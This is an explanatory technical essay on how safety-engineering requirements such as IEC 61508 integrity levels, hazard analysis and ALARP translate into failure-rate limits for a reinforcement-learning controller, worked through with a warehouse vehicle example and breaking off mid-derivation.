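# Safety and Risk-Aversion in Sequential Decision Making: Reliability Requirements for Learned Controllers

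## What do "safe" and "reliable" mean for a learned controller?

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine by a rule that an algorithm found through practice, rather than one that an engineer wrote. Reinforcement learning is the main family of methods for finding such rules when a task requires a sequence of decisions. It is a natural fit for robots, vehicles and process plants, where a wrong decision can injure someone. Safety engineers have dealt with such machines for decades. They specify how rarely a system may fail dangerously and require evidence that it meets that limit. Reinforcement-learning researchers came to the problem later and use different methods. They limit the unsafe events that a controller may cause during training, or they make it averse to bad outcomes. The two groups use the words "safety" and "risk" with only partly overlapping meanings.

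### A vehicle and its policy

Suppose a warehouse runs an automatic vehicle that carries pallets down aisles where people also walk. Ten times a second, a learned rule picks the vehicle's speed and steering angle. Each delivery takes three minutes, so the vehicle makes 20 deliveries an hour. The rule therefore makes 1,800 decisions per delivery and 36,000 per hour. The owner will accept at most one dangerous failure of the rule per million hours of driving, or $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per delivery.

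Reinforcement learning has standard terms for describing such a task. The *state* at each tenth of a second includes the vehicle's position, speed and load, the layout of the aisle, and where the people are and how they are moving. The *action* is the command for speed and steering. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, since a person may or may not step out from behind a rack. The *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to each step, say +10 for a delivered pallet and −0.01 for every tenth of a second on the way. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A *mission* is one complete delivery (researchers usually say "episode"). A *cost* is a number, separate from the reward, that records unsafe events during the mission. For example, it might be 1 if the vehicle strikes somebody and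 0 otherwise.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard model behind this vocabulary, the Markov decision process (the "MDP" of their title). The aim is the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a mission that $\pi$ steers, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance may bring, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

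The algorithm is given no description of how the warehouse works. In the simplest picture, it starts with an arbitrary policy, runs missions, checks which actions led to high totals, makes those actions more likely, and repeats this many times, often in a simulator. It also has to try actions that its current policy rates poorly, because one of them may be better. A common method is to take a random action with some small probability. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods ignore the risk of the actions they try, so exploration itself can cause damage or injury. In a real warehouse, this would mean an occasional random steering command next to a pedestrian.

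### Harm, hazard and dangerous failure

The engineers' vocabulary comes largely from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) examines and criticizes its definitions one by one. The standard defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, caused either directly or through damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", which Ladkin finds hard to interpret. He takes it to mean a state or event in which most of the causes of an accident are already present and only one or two more are needed. On this reading, the vehicle travelling at full speed two metres from a blind corner, with a worker on the other side, is in a hazardous state whether or not the worker steps out.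 This reading suits reinforcement learning because a designer can write a cost function that flags hazardous states.

The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not specify how to combine them. Ladkin uses his bicycle to show why this matters. He is certain to scratch himself on it now and then, and he has a small chance of dying on it. No single probability multiplied by a single severity describes both. An older definition handles this better by treating risk as an expected value. *Definitions and Terminology* traces it to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre. Its modern form multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. Expected total cost in reinforcement learning has the same form, provided that the cost measures severity.

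Safety is then freedom from unacceptable risk, where a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. Ladkin points out that by this definition German roads were safe when he wrote, because Germans kept driving even though more than 5,000 people a year were dying on them. He plainly dislikes this result, but the definition is still useful because it shows that no property of the machine alone makes it safe. Somebody has to say how much harm is tolerable, and for the warehouse that limit is the owner's figure of one dangerous failure per million hours.

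A failure is any event in which the system does not do what it should, and a dangerous failure is one that creates a hazard. Ladkin contrasts a car whose engine cuts out on starting, which annoys the driver, with one that loses a wheel at high speed or whose brakes do not respond. If the warehouse policy halts in front of a drifting plastic bag and stays there, the mission fails but nobody is in danger. If it does not brake for a person, the failure is dangerous. Only dangerous failures count towards the *failure rate*, which is the expected number of them per hour.

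### Safe but useless, reliable but unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. It can differ greatly from safety, as two variants of the vehicle show.

A warehouse vehicle left parked with its motor off will cause no dangerous failure in a million hours, unless it blocks a fire exit, but it will also deliver no pallets. Engineers routinely use this difference between safety and reliability. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes the fail-safe principle, by which a loss of power or signal puts a machine into a harmless condition, as when a ratchet holds a lift whose cable has snapped. The principle works only where a harmless condition exists, which is mostly true of a warehouse vehicle but not of an aircraft in flight. A learned policy might keep the vehicle parked, because standing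 still satisfies any limit on collisions and only the reward favors moving.

A controller can meet its specification perfectly reliably and still be unsafe if the specification is wrong. Suppose a vehicle's designer defines the cost function as contact at the front bumper and forgets that the load sticks out at the sides. The trained policy keeps the front bumper clear of people in every mission but occasionally hits someone's shoulder with a pallet. No amount of testing against the same cost function would reveal the fault.

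Carrone opens with a real case of this sort, the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, a rocket with different requirements. During the ascent, a number grew too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to, and the guidance unit shut down. Its backup, with identical hardware and software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then treated the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight, though no part had worn out. According to Carrone, engineers used to assume, often implicitly, that safety would follow from reliability, which they calculated by adding up the random failure rates of the components. That sum doesn't account for software faults, because software does not wear out.

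### Safety integrity levels

Reliability nonetheless comes back in through the standard's central notion. *Safety integrity* is the likelihood that a safety-related system performs its required safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period. This is the definition of reliability again, with one restriction: it covers only the functions that keep people from harm. IEC 61508 divides it into four bands, the safety integrity levels or SILs. Carrone gives the bands in both of their forms:

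| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

Each band includes its lower bound and excludes its upper one. The per-demand column is for functions that wait for an emergency and act at most once a year, such as a shutdown valve. The per-hour column is for functions that act often or all the time. The hourly figures are lower by a factor of ten thousand mostly because the unit changes, although Carrone calls them more demanding by that factor. A year has roughly $10^4$ hours, so a protective device that faces one emergency a year and fails in one of every hundred has about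 $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, which puts it at the edge of SIL 2 in either column.

The warehouse policy steers continuously, so the hourly column applies, and the owner's figure of $10^{-6}$ falls on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 2 is the sensible reading because the figure is a ceiling, and rates below it, down to $10^{-7}$, belong to that band. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, also list $10^{-6}$ per hour as the highest rate that SIL 2 allows. This is lenient compared with the limits they cite for other industries, which are $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft. Still, a million hours is 114 years of continuous driving, so a hundred such vehicles working round the clock would average a little under one dangerous failure a year between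 them.

Treating each of the policy's decisions as a "demand" and using the other column would be a bad mistake. SIL 4, the strictest level, allows up to one failure in 10,000 demands, which at 36,000 decisions an hour would permit more than three failures an hour. Dividing the owner's hourly figure by the same number of decisions leaves about $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ dangerous failures per decision. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) includes a similar calculation for an image classifier that handles ten images a second. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, the loosest hourly target in aviation, the classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. Such calculations are too strict because they assume that every wrong output is a failure of the whole system. A poor steering command that lasts a tenth of a second usually has no effect, and Lohn notes that the levels apply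 to systems and functions, whose individual components may be less reliable.

The levels are more than failure rates. Carrone says that nobody can show a software-based system to have met the hourly figures. The figures instead determine how rigorous the development must be. SIL 1 already requires a quality system, thorough verification, documentation of all decisions and independent assessment, and each higher level requires more. Following this process raises confidence that a system meets the rate but doesn't prove it. Lohn concedes that reading the levels as plain failure rates does the standards a disservice, but does so anyway because designers of AI systems need some idea of the order of magnitude. The rates are the right place to start when comparing a requirement with a training constraint, but a certifier would also ask for the rigorous development process.

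The IEC 61508 committee is only now settling whether the standard covers learned software at all. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and voting on the third is due to close on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The draft scope, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into three classes. The standard would apply to class I on its own and to class II only together with a separate technical specification. The scope makes no such provision for class III algorithms, though the hardware that runs them could still be assigned a SIL. A developer of the warehouse policy would first have to argue which class it belongs to.

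### Two starting points

An engineer who works to this standard starts with a tolerated rate of harm and uses hazard analysis to turn it into requirements on parts of the system. The engineer must then provide evidence that the finished system meets those requirements. The process takes little account of how well the vehicle delivers pallets.

Reinforcement learning starts instead with an objective to maximise. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. The definition doesn't specify a failure rate or mention evidence. Their survey, whose classification is commonly used in the field, separates methods that make exploration less dangerous, for instance with a teacher's advice, from methods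 that change what the algorithm optimises. Most methods of the second kind use one of three criteria, and a fourth group covers the other criteria, several of them from finance.

The *worst-case* criterion selects the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. García and Fernández illustrate it with an example from Heger (1994). Leaving out a small term common to both, policy A earns 311 on average and policy B earns 310, but A can drop to 44 while B never earns less than 310. Ordinary reinforcement learning selects A and the worst-case criterion selects B, which seems right. However, the criterion is too cautious when disaster is always possible but very unlikely. If there is any chance that a person steps out, the worst outcome of driving is a collision, so the criterion favors leaving the vehicle parked.

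*Risk-sensitive* criteria trade reward against a measure of risk, with a parameter that sets the weight on risk. The measure can be the variance of the return, the probability of entering an error state, or conditional value at risk (the average cost over the worst fraction of missions). *Constrained* criteria keep the reward as the objective and bound another quantity. Kushwaha and colleagues call this the prevalent formalism of recent years, usually as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the controller maximises expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit $d$.

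These last two families overlap. García and Fernández classify a 2005 method by Geibel and Wysotzki as risk-sensitive because it weighs the probability of an error state against the return, while Kushwaha and colleagues list the same work as constrained. For a safety engineer, a risk-sensitive method means choosing a weight, and a constrained method means setting a limit. The right weight can't be read directly from a tolerated accident rate, whereas a maximum for some measure of harm at least has the same form as a safety requirement.

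The warehouse owner could express the reliability requirement as a training constraint by setting the cost to 1 for a mission with a dangerous failure and 0 for any other, and setting $d$ to $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The constraint and the requirement would then be the same number. But at that rate, ten million training missions would contain only 0.5 dangerous failures on average, and the missions may all take place in a simulated warehouse that leaves out events such as a person kneeling to tie a shoelace. When does a limit in training amount to a reliability requirement?

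## How is a tolerable accident rate turned into a requirement on the policy?

The safety of someone walking in the aisle depends on the whole vehicle, including its brakes, sensors and policy. The owner's limit on the policy is therefore a share of the vehicle's limit, which in this example is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or $10^{-5}$ per hour. To derive that share, a safety engineer defines where the vehicle may drive, looks for hazards, judges how severe they are and how often people encounter them, and chooses a tolerable rate of dangerous failures. The engineer then divides that rate among the components and converts the policy's share into units that training and testing can use.

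### Where the vehicle may drive

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a system is allowed to operate. It can be very narrow. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. That system works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The warehouse vehicle's domain might be lit indoor aisles with dry floors, speeds up to 2 m/s and loads no wider than the pallet. The failure rate applies only inside the domain, so the vehicle also needs a way to detect when it is leaving the domain, for instance when a burst pipe floods an aisle.

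With a learned policy, the engineer also has to compare the domain with the training conditions. If the owner permits wet floors but the simulator never included them, nobody knows how the policy brakes on them. The engineer can add wet floors to the training or remove them from the domain.

### Finding the hazards

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is an old and widely used technique that chemical engineers developed for process plants. A team applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "less", "more" and "too late", to each thing the system should do. For every combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause the deviation and what would follow. Applied to the vehicle's braking, "no" means that it drives on towards a person, and "more" means that it brakes so hard that the pallet slides off. The effect of "too late" is easy to calculate. At 2 m/s, with a deceleration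 of 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop, and each decision step of delay by the policy adds 20 centimetres.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is newer and starts from commands. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents can come from interactions between components that all work as specified. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This behavior was expected, but the software requirements omitted it. The software registered the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

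An STPA team names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which feedback comes back. For each command, the team looks for the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard, works out why the controller might issue it there, and writes constraints to prevent it. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which for the vehicle's brake might look like this:

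| Type of unsafe command | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Not given | The policy does not brake when a person steps into the aisle |
| Given | The policy brakes hard in a bend while carrying a tall load, which tips over |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The policy brakes when the person is already closer than the stopping distance |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The policy releases the brake while the person is still in the way |

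Whether each of these commands is safe depends on the context. Hard braking, for example, is right in a straight aisle but wrong in the bend, so every entry has to include its context.

STPA suits a learned policy well. Analyzing how each part may break reveals little about a neural network, because a network that steers into a pedestrian is computing exactly what its parameters prescribe. With STPA, the team only has to identify the situations in which a given command would be hazardous, which it can do without understanding the network. STPA does not produce a rate, though. Leveson and Thomas even reject failure probabilities for software, arguing that software failures are not random events, so whether a learned policy can have a failure rate at all needs separate treatment. They also report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. That claim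 deserves some caution, because Leveson invented the method and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons.

The US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron used STPA on a large drone, the XQ-58A, before reinforcement-learning agents first flew it in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes three sessions over eleven days, in which the team assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and found that several safeguards could not cope. The limiters clipped each command separately, so they let through dangerous combinations of permitted commands, as well as commands that swung back and forth more and more widely. The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control, because the "autonomy mode" display could be on even when the agent was not flying. The warehouse vehicle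 could have the same weakness as the limiters if separate devices cap its speed and steering angle, and driving at both limits tips the load.

### A drone among trees

Bowers and Thomas did not examine the policy itself. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) tried to find a policy's unsafe commands by experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides for the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US research network. A policy trained end to end has no separate modules to show in a control diagram, so they divided a drone's mission into phases and disturbed each phase in turn. The drone succeeded in 100% of runs under baseline conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, success in wind rose to 95%.

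The same team gives the details in a later paper, *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026). They worked entirely in simulation, with a small quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. The percentages cover a single phase of the mission, getting around an obstacle, and the first three are based on 20 runs each. The new obstacle was a cluster of three trees instead of one, and the wind blew at 9 m/s, which they call "medium". At 18 m/s, success dropped to 40%.

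The drop from 100% to 90% is only two failures in 20 runs, which is weak evidence that the extra trees mattered. If they had made no difference, both failures would still have fallen in the same set of 20 runs about half the time. The nine failures in wind are far too many to be due to chance. The recovery to 95% is harder to judge because the slides do not give the number of runs, and the paper describes the additional training but omits its results for lack of space.

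The definition of success is a bigger problem. The team lists flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle as a hazard. The paper reports that the drone did this even in the baseline condition, where it scored 100%, but the baseline slide shows that it kept the required separation. A run could apparently contain a hazard and still count as a success. The team nevertheless concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, where one run in 20 failed. That proportion is a million times the $5 \times 10^{-8}$ per mission allowed for the warehouse policy. The exercise is good evidence that disturbing a policy phase by phase can expose conditions it cannot handle, but it is far too small to establish a failure rate.

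It also varied the trees and the wind separately. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a related study of drone landing, found that combined disturbances raised failure rates by up to 60%, which suggests that testing one disturbance at a time can miss the worst cases.

### Severity and exposure

The same hazard is more dangerous in some situations than in others. For example, a vehicle that does not respond to people poses more danger at a shift change than in an empty aisle at night. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508, therefore uses hazardous events, each combining a hazard with an operational situation, according to *Risk Management Core* (2023). Engineers rate each event by its severity, how often the situation arises (exposure), and the chance that the people involved can avoid harm (controllability).

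Instead of ratings, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, use numbers. They take Swedish injury data and set a separate limit for each severity, with impact speed as the measure. A car may hit a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h once in 100,000 hours. Each further 10 km/h makes the limit ten times stricter, up to one impact in a billion hours above 40 km/h. For exposure, they assume that a car driving at 50 km/h on urban roads meets a pedestrian in the road once in 1,000 hours. The largest permissible probability of an impact per encounter is then

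$$p = \frac{\text{hours between encounters}}{\text{tolerable hours between impacts}} = \frac{10^3}{10^9} = 10^{-6}$$

for impacts above 40 km/h, and $10^{-2}$ for those below 10 km/h.

The exposure figure is the weak point because it treats encounters as a property of the road. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that exposure cannot be independent of the driving system. A warehouse policy that learns to save time by cutting close around the ends of racks will meet more people at short range than one that swings wide. Retraining can therefore change the exposure, so the engineer has to estimate it again for each new version.

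### How much risk is acceptable?

British law requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, takes its test from a 1949 court case about a road in a coal mine. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a second scanner would halve the vehicle's dangerous failures. An owner who has already met a fixed target could leave it out, but under ALARP the owner must fit it unless the burden is grossly disproportionate, and being short of money does not remove that duty.

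The outer limits on tolerable risk are still numerical. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, divides risk into intolerable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. The operator must reduce intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For workers in large industrial plants, Goldman and Tsotsos cite a maximum risk of death of $10^{-3}$ per year and a target of $10^{-6}$.

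The owner can check the vehicle's limit against these figures. A worker who spends 2,000 hours a year near the vehicle would experience $2{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 0.02$ dangerous failures a year. If one in a hundred of these failures killed the worker, the annual risk of death would be $2 \times 10^{-4}$. This is below the maximum but 200 times the target, so the owner would have to show that further measures are not reasonably practicable.

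The main complaint about ALARP is that it is vague. HSE has no formula for how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and says it depends on the circumstances of each case. This seldom matters in ordinary workplaces, because an employer can follow established good practice. Little exists so far for learned controllers, and HSE warns that even a practice followed by a whole industry may not be good enough. Numerical limits have critics too. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how industry handles such targets.

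A second rule is that the new system must be no worse than the human or machine it replaces. In automated driving, the goal is often a "positive risk balance", meaning less harm overall than without the system, and Werling and colleagues give this as the aim of BMW's framework. The rule is easy to explain to the public, and past accident records supply a baseline, though an incomplete one. Krook and colleagues point out that studies of accidents with human drivers give no insight into the situations those drivers already handle safely. If a forklift driver sees a colleague's feet under a rack and slows down, no accident is recorded, but a policy might fail in that situation.

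Looking only at total risk can also hide a shift of risk from one person to another. Replacing forklifts protects their drivers from being crushed when one tips over, but may put people on foot in more danger. If a safety measure creates a different hazard for other people, HSE requires the employer to reduce that hazard as low as reasonably practicable in its own right. The employer may not introduce the measure if the new risk, once controlled, exceeds the old one.

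### Dividing the rate among components

The limit for each component can be much stricter than the limit for the whole system. In aviation, Goldman and Tsotsos give $10^{-7}$ failures per flight hour for the whole aircraft and $10^{-9}$ for each key component. In the warehouse, the engineer allots one tenth of the vehicle's $10^{-5}$ to the policy and the rest to the brakes, sensors, motors and everything else. The engineer chooses this fraction by judgment and could allot more to the policy if the vehicle had excellent brakes.

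This simple split assumes that a dangerous failure of any component is a dangerous failure of the vehicle. Redundancy relaxes that assumption. Werling and colleagues give the example of three sensors that trigger the brakes when at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed zero, one and two pedestrians respectively, which gives failure probabilities of roughly 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, the combination fails with a probability of only $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, and the developers need about a hundredth of the data that testing it as a black box would require. An independent monitor could loosen the requirement on the policy even further. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) proposes that such a monitor take over the integrity level originally assigned to the learned component,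 which then no longer counts as safety-related.

This budget does not account for accidents like the Mars Polar Lander's. Suppose the vehicle's detector is allowed to report a person's position up to half a second late, but the policy was trained on reports without delay. The vehicle can then hit someone even though both components meet their specifications and neither has used any of its share of the budget. Krook and colleagues try to prevent this by proving mathematically that the component requirements together guarantee the system requirement. They give each assumption in the proof a rate at which the component may violate it, and the combined rates must stay within the system's limit. The proof would reveal the policy designers' unstated assumption that reports arrive without delay. But it covers only the models, so someone still has to show that the real policy and the real warehouse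 behave like them.

### From hours to missions and decisions

The remaining conversions are simple divisions, but each one adds an assumption:

| Limit | Value | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, per hour | $10^{-5}$ | The acceptance rule permits this rate |
| Policy, per hour | $10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$ | The components' failures add up to the vehicle's failures |
| Policy, per mission | $10^{-6} / 20 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ | The vehicle completes 20 missions in each hour of driving |
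| Policy, per decision | $5 \times 10^{-8} / 1{,}800 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | Failures spread evenly over decisions, and each one comes from a single decision |

The per-mission figure is the one a training algorithm can use, because the algorithm adds up cost over a mission. It is an average over the missions the vehicle drives in use. If developers sensibly train heavily on crowded aisles, the failure rate in training will differ from the rate in use until they weight each kind of mission by how often it occurs in use. The figure also changes with mission length. If a new layout doubles the length of a mission to six minutes, the vehicle completes ten an hour and the same hourly limit permits $10^{-7}$ per mission.

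The per-decision figure has little practical use. Decisions a tenth of a second apart respond to nearly the same scene, so a policy that overlooks a person once will probably overlook them again in the next decision. A collision usually results from a run of such errors, and its probability cannot be calculated by treating the 1,800 decisions as independent.

An encounter, as in the calculation by Krook and colleagues, is a better unit for testing than an hour. If a person steps in front of the vehicle once every ten hours, and all the policy's dangerous failures happen in such encounters, the hourly limit becomes $10^{-6} \times 10 = 10^{-5}$ per encounter. A simulator can produce encounters without the empty driving in between. However, the result is only as accurate as the ten-hour estimate, which depends on how the policy drives.

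### What an hourly rate leaves out

An hourly limit on dangerous failures treats a bruised ankle the same as a death. The separate limits for different impact speeds fix this, but they replace one requirement with several, and the cost function then has to record how hard the vehicle hits someone as well as whether it does. Even then, a single accident that kills several people needs extra weight. HSE wants judgments about gross disproportion to reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

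The limit also applies to each vehicle separately, so it doesn't cap the total risk to a person who works near several. If ten vehicles share the aisles where the worker spends those 2,000 hours, the worker's annual risk of death can reach $2 \times 10^{-3}$, twice the maximum, even if each vehicle meets its limit of $10^{-5}$ per hour. HSE has employers assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, which would reveal the excess risk.

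Hazards that nobody listed are the hardest to deal with. Werling and colleagues note that under ISO 26262 an engineer considers potholes only if the description of the vehicle's function includes a requirement about them. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes its goal as reducing known and unknown unsafe situations until the remaining risk is acceptable, but developers can only estimate how much of the unknown remains. STPA can also miss hazards. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but the people doing the analysis still have to think of the contexts. If none of them thinks of a worker kneeling to tie a shoelace, the event gets no share of the $10^{-6}$ and no entry in the cost function,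 and the policy can satisfy every written requirement while exceeding its limit in the aisles.

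## Can a learned policy have a failure rate?

The owner's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours implies that the policy fails at random, like a relay. Many safety engineers reject this view for software. A relay's contacts burn and wear, and identical relays in identical circuits fail at different times. Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Engineers therefore separate *random* hardware failures from *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, the design or the code.

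IEC 61508 quantifies random failures and handles design faults mainly by prescribing how to develop the software. Other standards also avoid quantifying software errors. Lohn quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, under which the likelihood of such an error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". IEC 61508 is not entirely consistent on this, since its part on software, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recommends probabilistic testing and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4.

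Prescribing the development process works less well for a learned policy than for ordinary software. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, points out that developers build AI by methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Other safety arguments have to fill the resulting gap. A reviewer can read every line of the training algorithm's code, but the vehicle's braking behavior depends on parameters set by training. A failure rate would therefore be even more useful for a learned policy than for ordinary software, provided that the rate is meaningful.

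### Chance comes from the situations

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the distinction between random and systematic failures "very misleading". "Systematic" describes only how a fault produces a failure once the right input arrives, and nobody can predict when that input will arrive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, turn this into a model. They take the set of all demands that a program could face, mark those on which it fails, and assign each demand a probability of occurring in use. This probability distribution is the *operational profile*, and the program's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the marked demands.

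For the warehouse policy, a demand can be a mission, and an engineer can group missions into kinds of situation. The probability of a dangerous failure per mission is then

$$p = \sum_i q_i f_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the frequency of situation $i$ and $f_i$ is the probability that the policy fails dangerously in it. If the engineer described every situation down to the last detail, and the policy always chose the same action for the same observation, each $f_i$ would be 0 or 1. Broad groups have values in between because they contain missions of both kinds.

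Suppose the warehouse replaces its single shift change with staggered shifts, so that ten times as many missions run through one. With invented figures, the sum changes like this:

| Situation | $f_i$ | $q_i$ before | $q_i f_i$ before | $q_i$ after | $q_i f_i$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet aisles | $10^{-9}$ | 90% | $0.09 \times 10^{-8}$ | 90% | $0.09 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| A few people about | $10^{-7}$ | 9.9% | $0.99 \times 10^{-8}$ | 9% | $0.90 \times 10^{-8}$ |
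| Shift change | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.1% | $2.00 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1% | $20.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Total, $p$ | | | $3.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | | $21 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The policy met the limit of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ before the change and exceeded it fourfold afterwards, although its parameters stayed the same. Littlewood concludes more generally that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment. A failure rate quoted for a policy is therefore of little use unless the supplier also specifies the kind of warehouse it applies to.

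Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same idea to classifiers by estimating the probability of misclassifying a random input from actual use. Zhao (2021), in *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, explains how to calculate it. The analyst divides the input space into cells small enough to have one correct label each, estimates how often each cell occurs in use and how often the classifier errs within it, and averages the error rates, weighted by how often each cell occurs. Zhao acknowledges that this is difficult because the inputs have so many dimensions that any realistic amount of data covers them sparsely, and because errors within a cell can be very rare.

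The warehouse owner can more easily account for shift changes because they are listed on a roster. There is no record of the kneeling worker, so that case adds nothing to the calculated $p$.

Conventional software does reach rates near the owner's limit. Littlewood and colleagues cite estimates from operating records of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ failures per hour for some control and monitoring systems, and tentative ones between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$ for avionics. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the rates required of life-critical software without an impractically large amount of testing. This does not affect the definition of $p$, because a policy can have a failure rate that nobody can measure.

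### A policy affects what it encounters

The sum assumes that the frequencies $q_i$ depend on the warehouse and not on the policy. This is reasonable for the main example in Littlewood and colleagues, a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, because the program doesn't cause the emergencies and they come months apart. But a policy that steers a vehicle causes many of its own situations, such as the close encounters at the ends of racks. Errors can also build on each other within a mission. A slightly wrong steering command takes the vehicle closer to a rack than it ever came in training, and the policy has to choose the next command from that unfamiliar position.

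An engineer can avoid the circularity by defining a situation only through things outside the policy's control. These include the starting position, the load, the state of the floor, and where each person is going to walk. Call one complete set of such circumstances $w$. Then

$$p(\pi) = \sum_w q(w)\, f(\pi, w),$$

where $f(\pi, w)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ causes a dangerous failure at any point of a mission under $w$. The frequencies $q(w)$ are now the same for every policy, and all the consequences of its steering are inside $f$. This resembles a device that Littlewood and colleagues use for the reactor, where one demand stands for an emergency's whole course over time.

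The formula also shows which evidence an engineer can reuse. A simulator can run two policies under the same circumstances $w$, which lets the engineer compare them fairly. A camera recording made while the old policy was driving is a poor substitute, because once the new policy steers differently, the camera would capture different images from those in the recording.

The separation is not perfect, since people react to vehicles. Workers who notice that the vehicle always brakes may step out in front of it more readily, which makes $q(w)$ depend on the policy. Missions also affect each other, for instance when the vehicle leaves a pallet that blocks the view for the next twenty missions. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) assumes a stationary series of independent inputs, and anyone who quotes a single failure rate per mission implicitly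 assumes the same. Here, the assumption is plausible only once workers have got used to the policy, and a new version of the policy may invalidate it again.

### Which hardware models carry over

The simplest hardware model, a *constant failure rate*, carries over well. If missions are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ missions without a dangerous failure is

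$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

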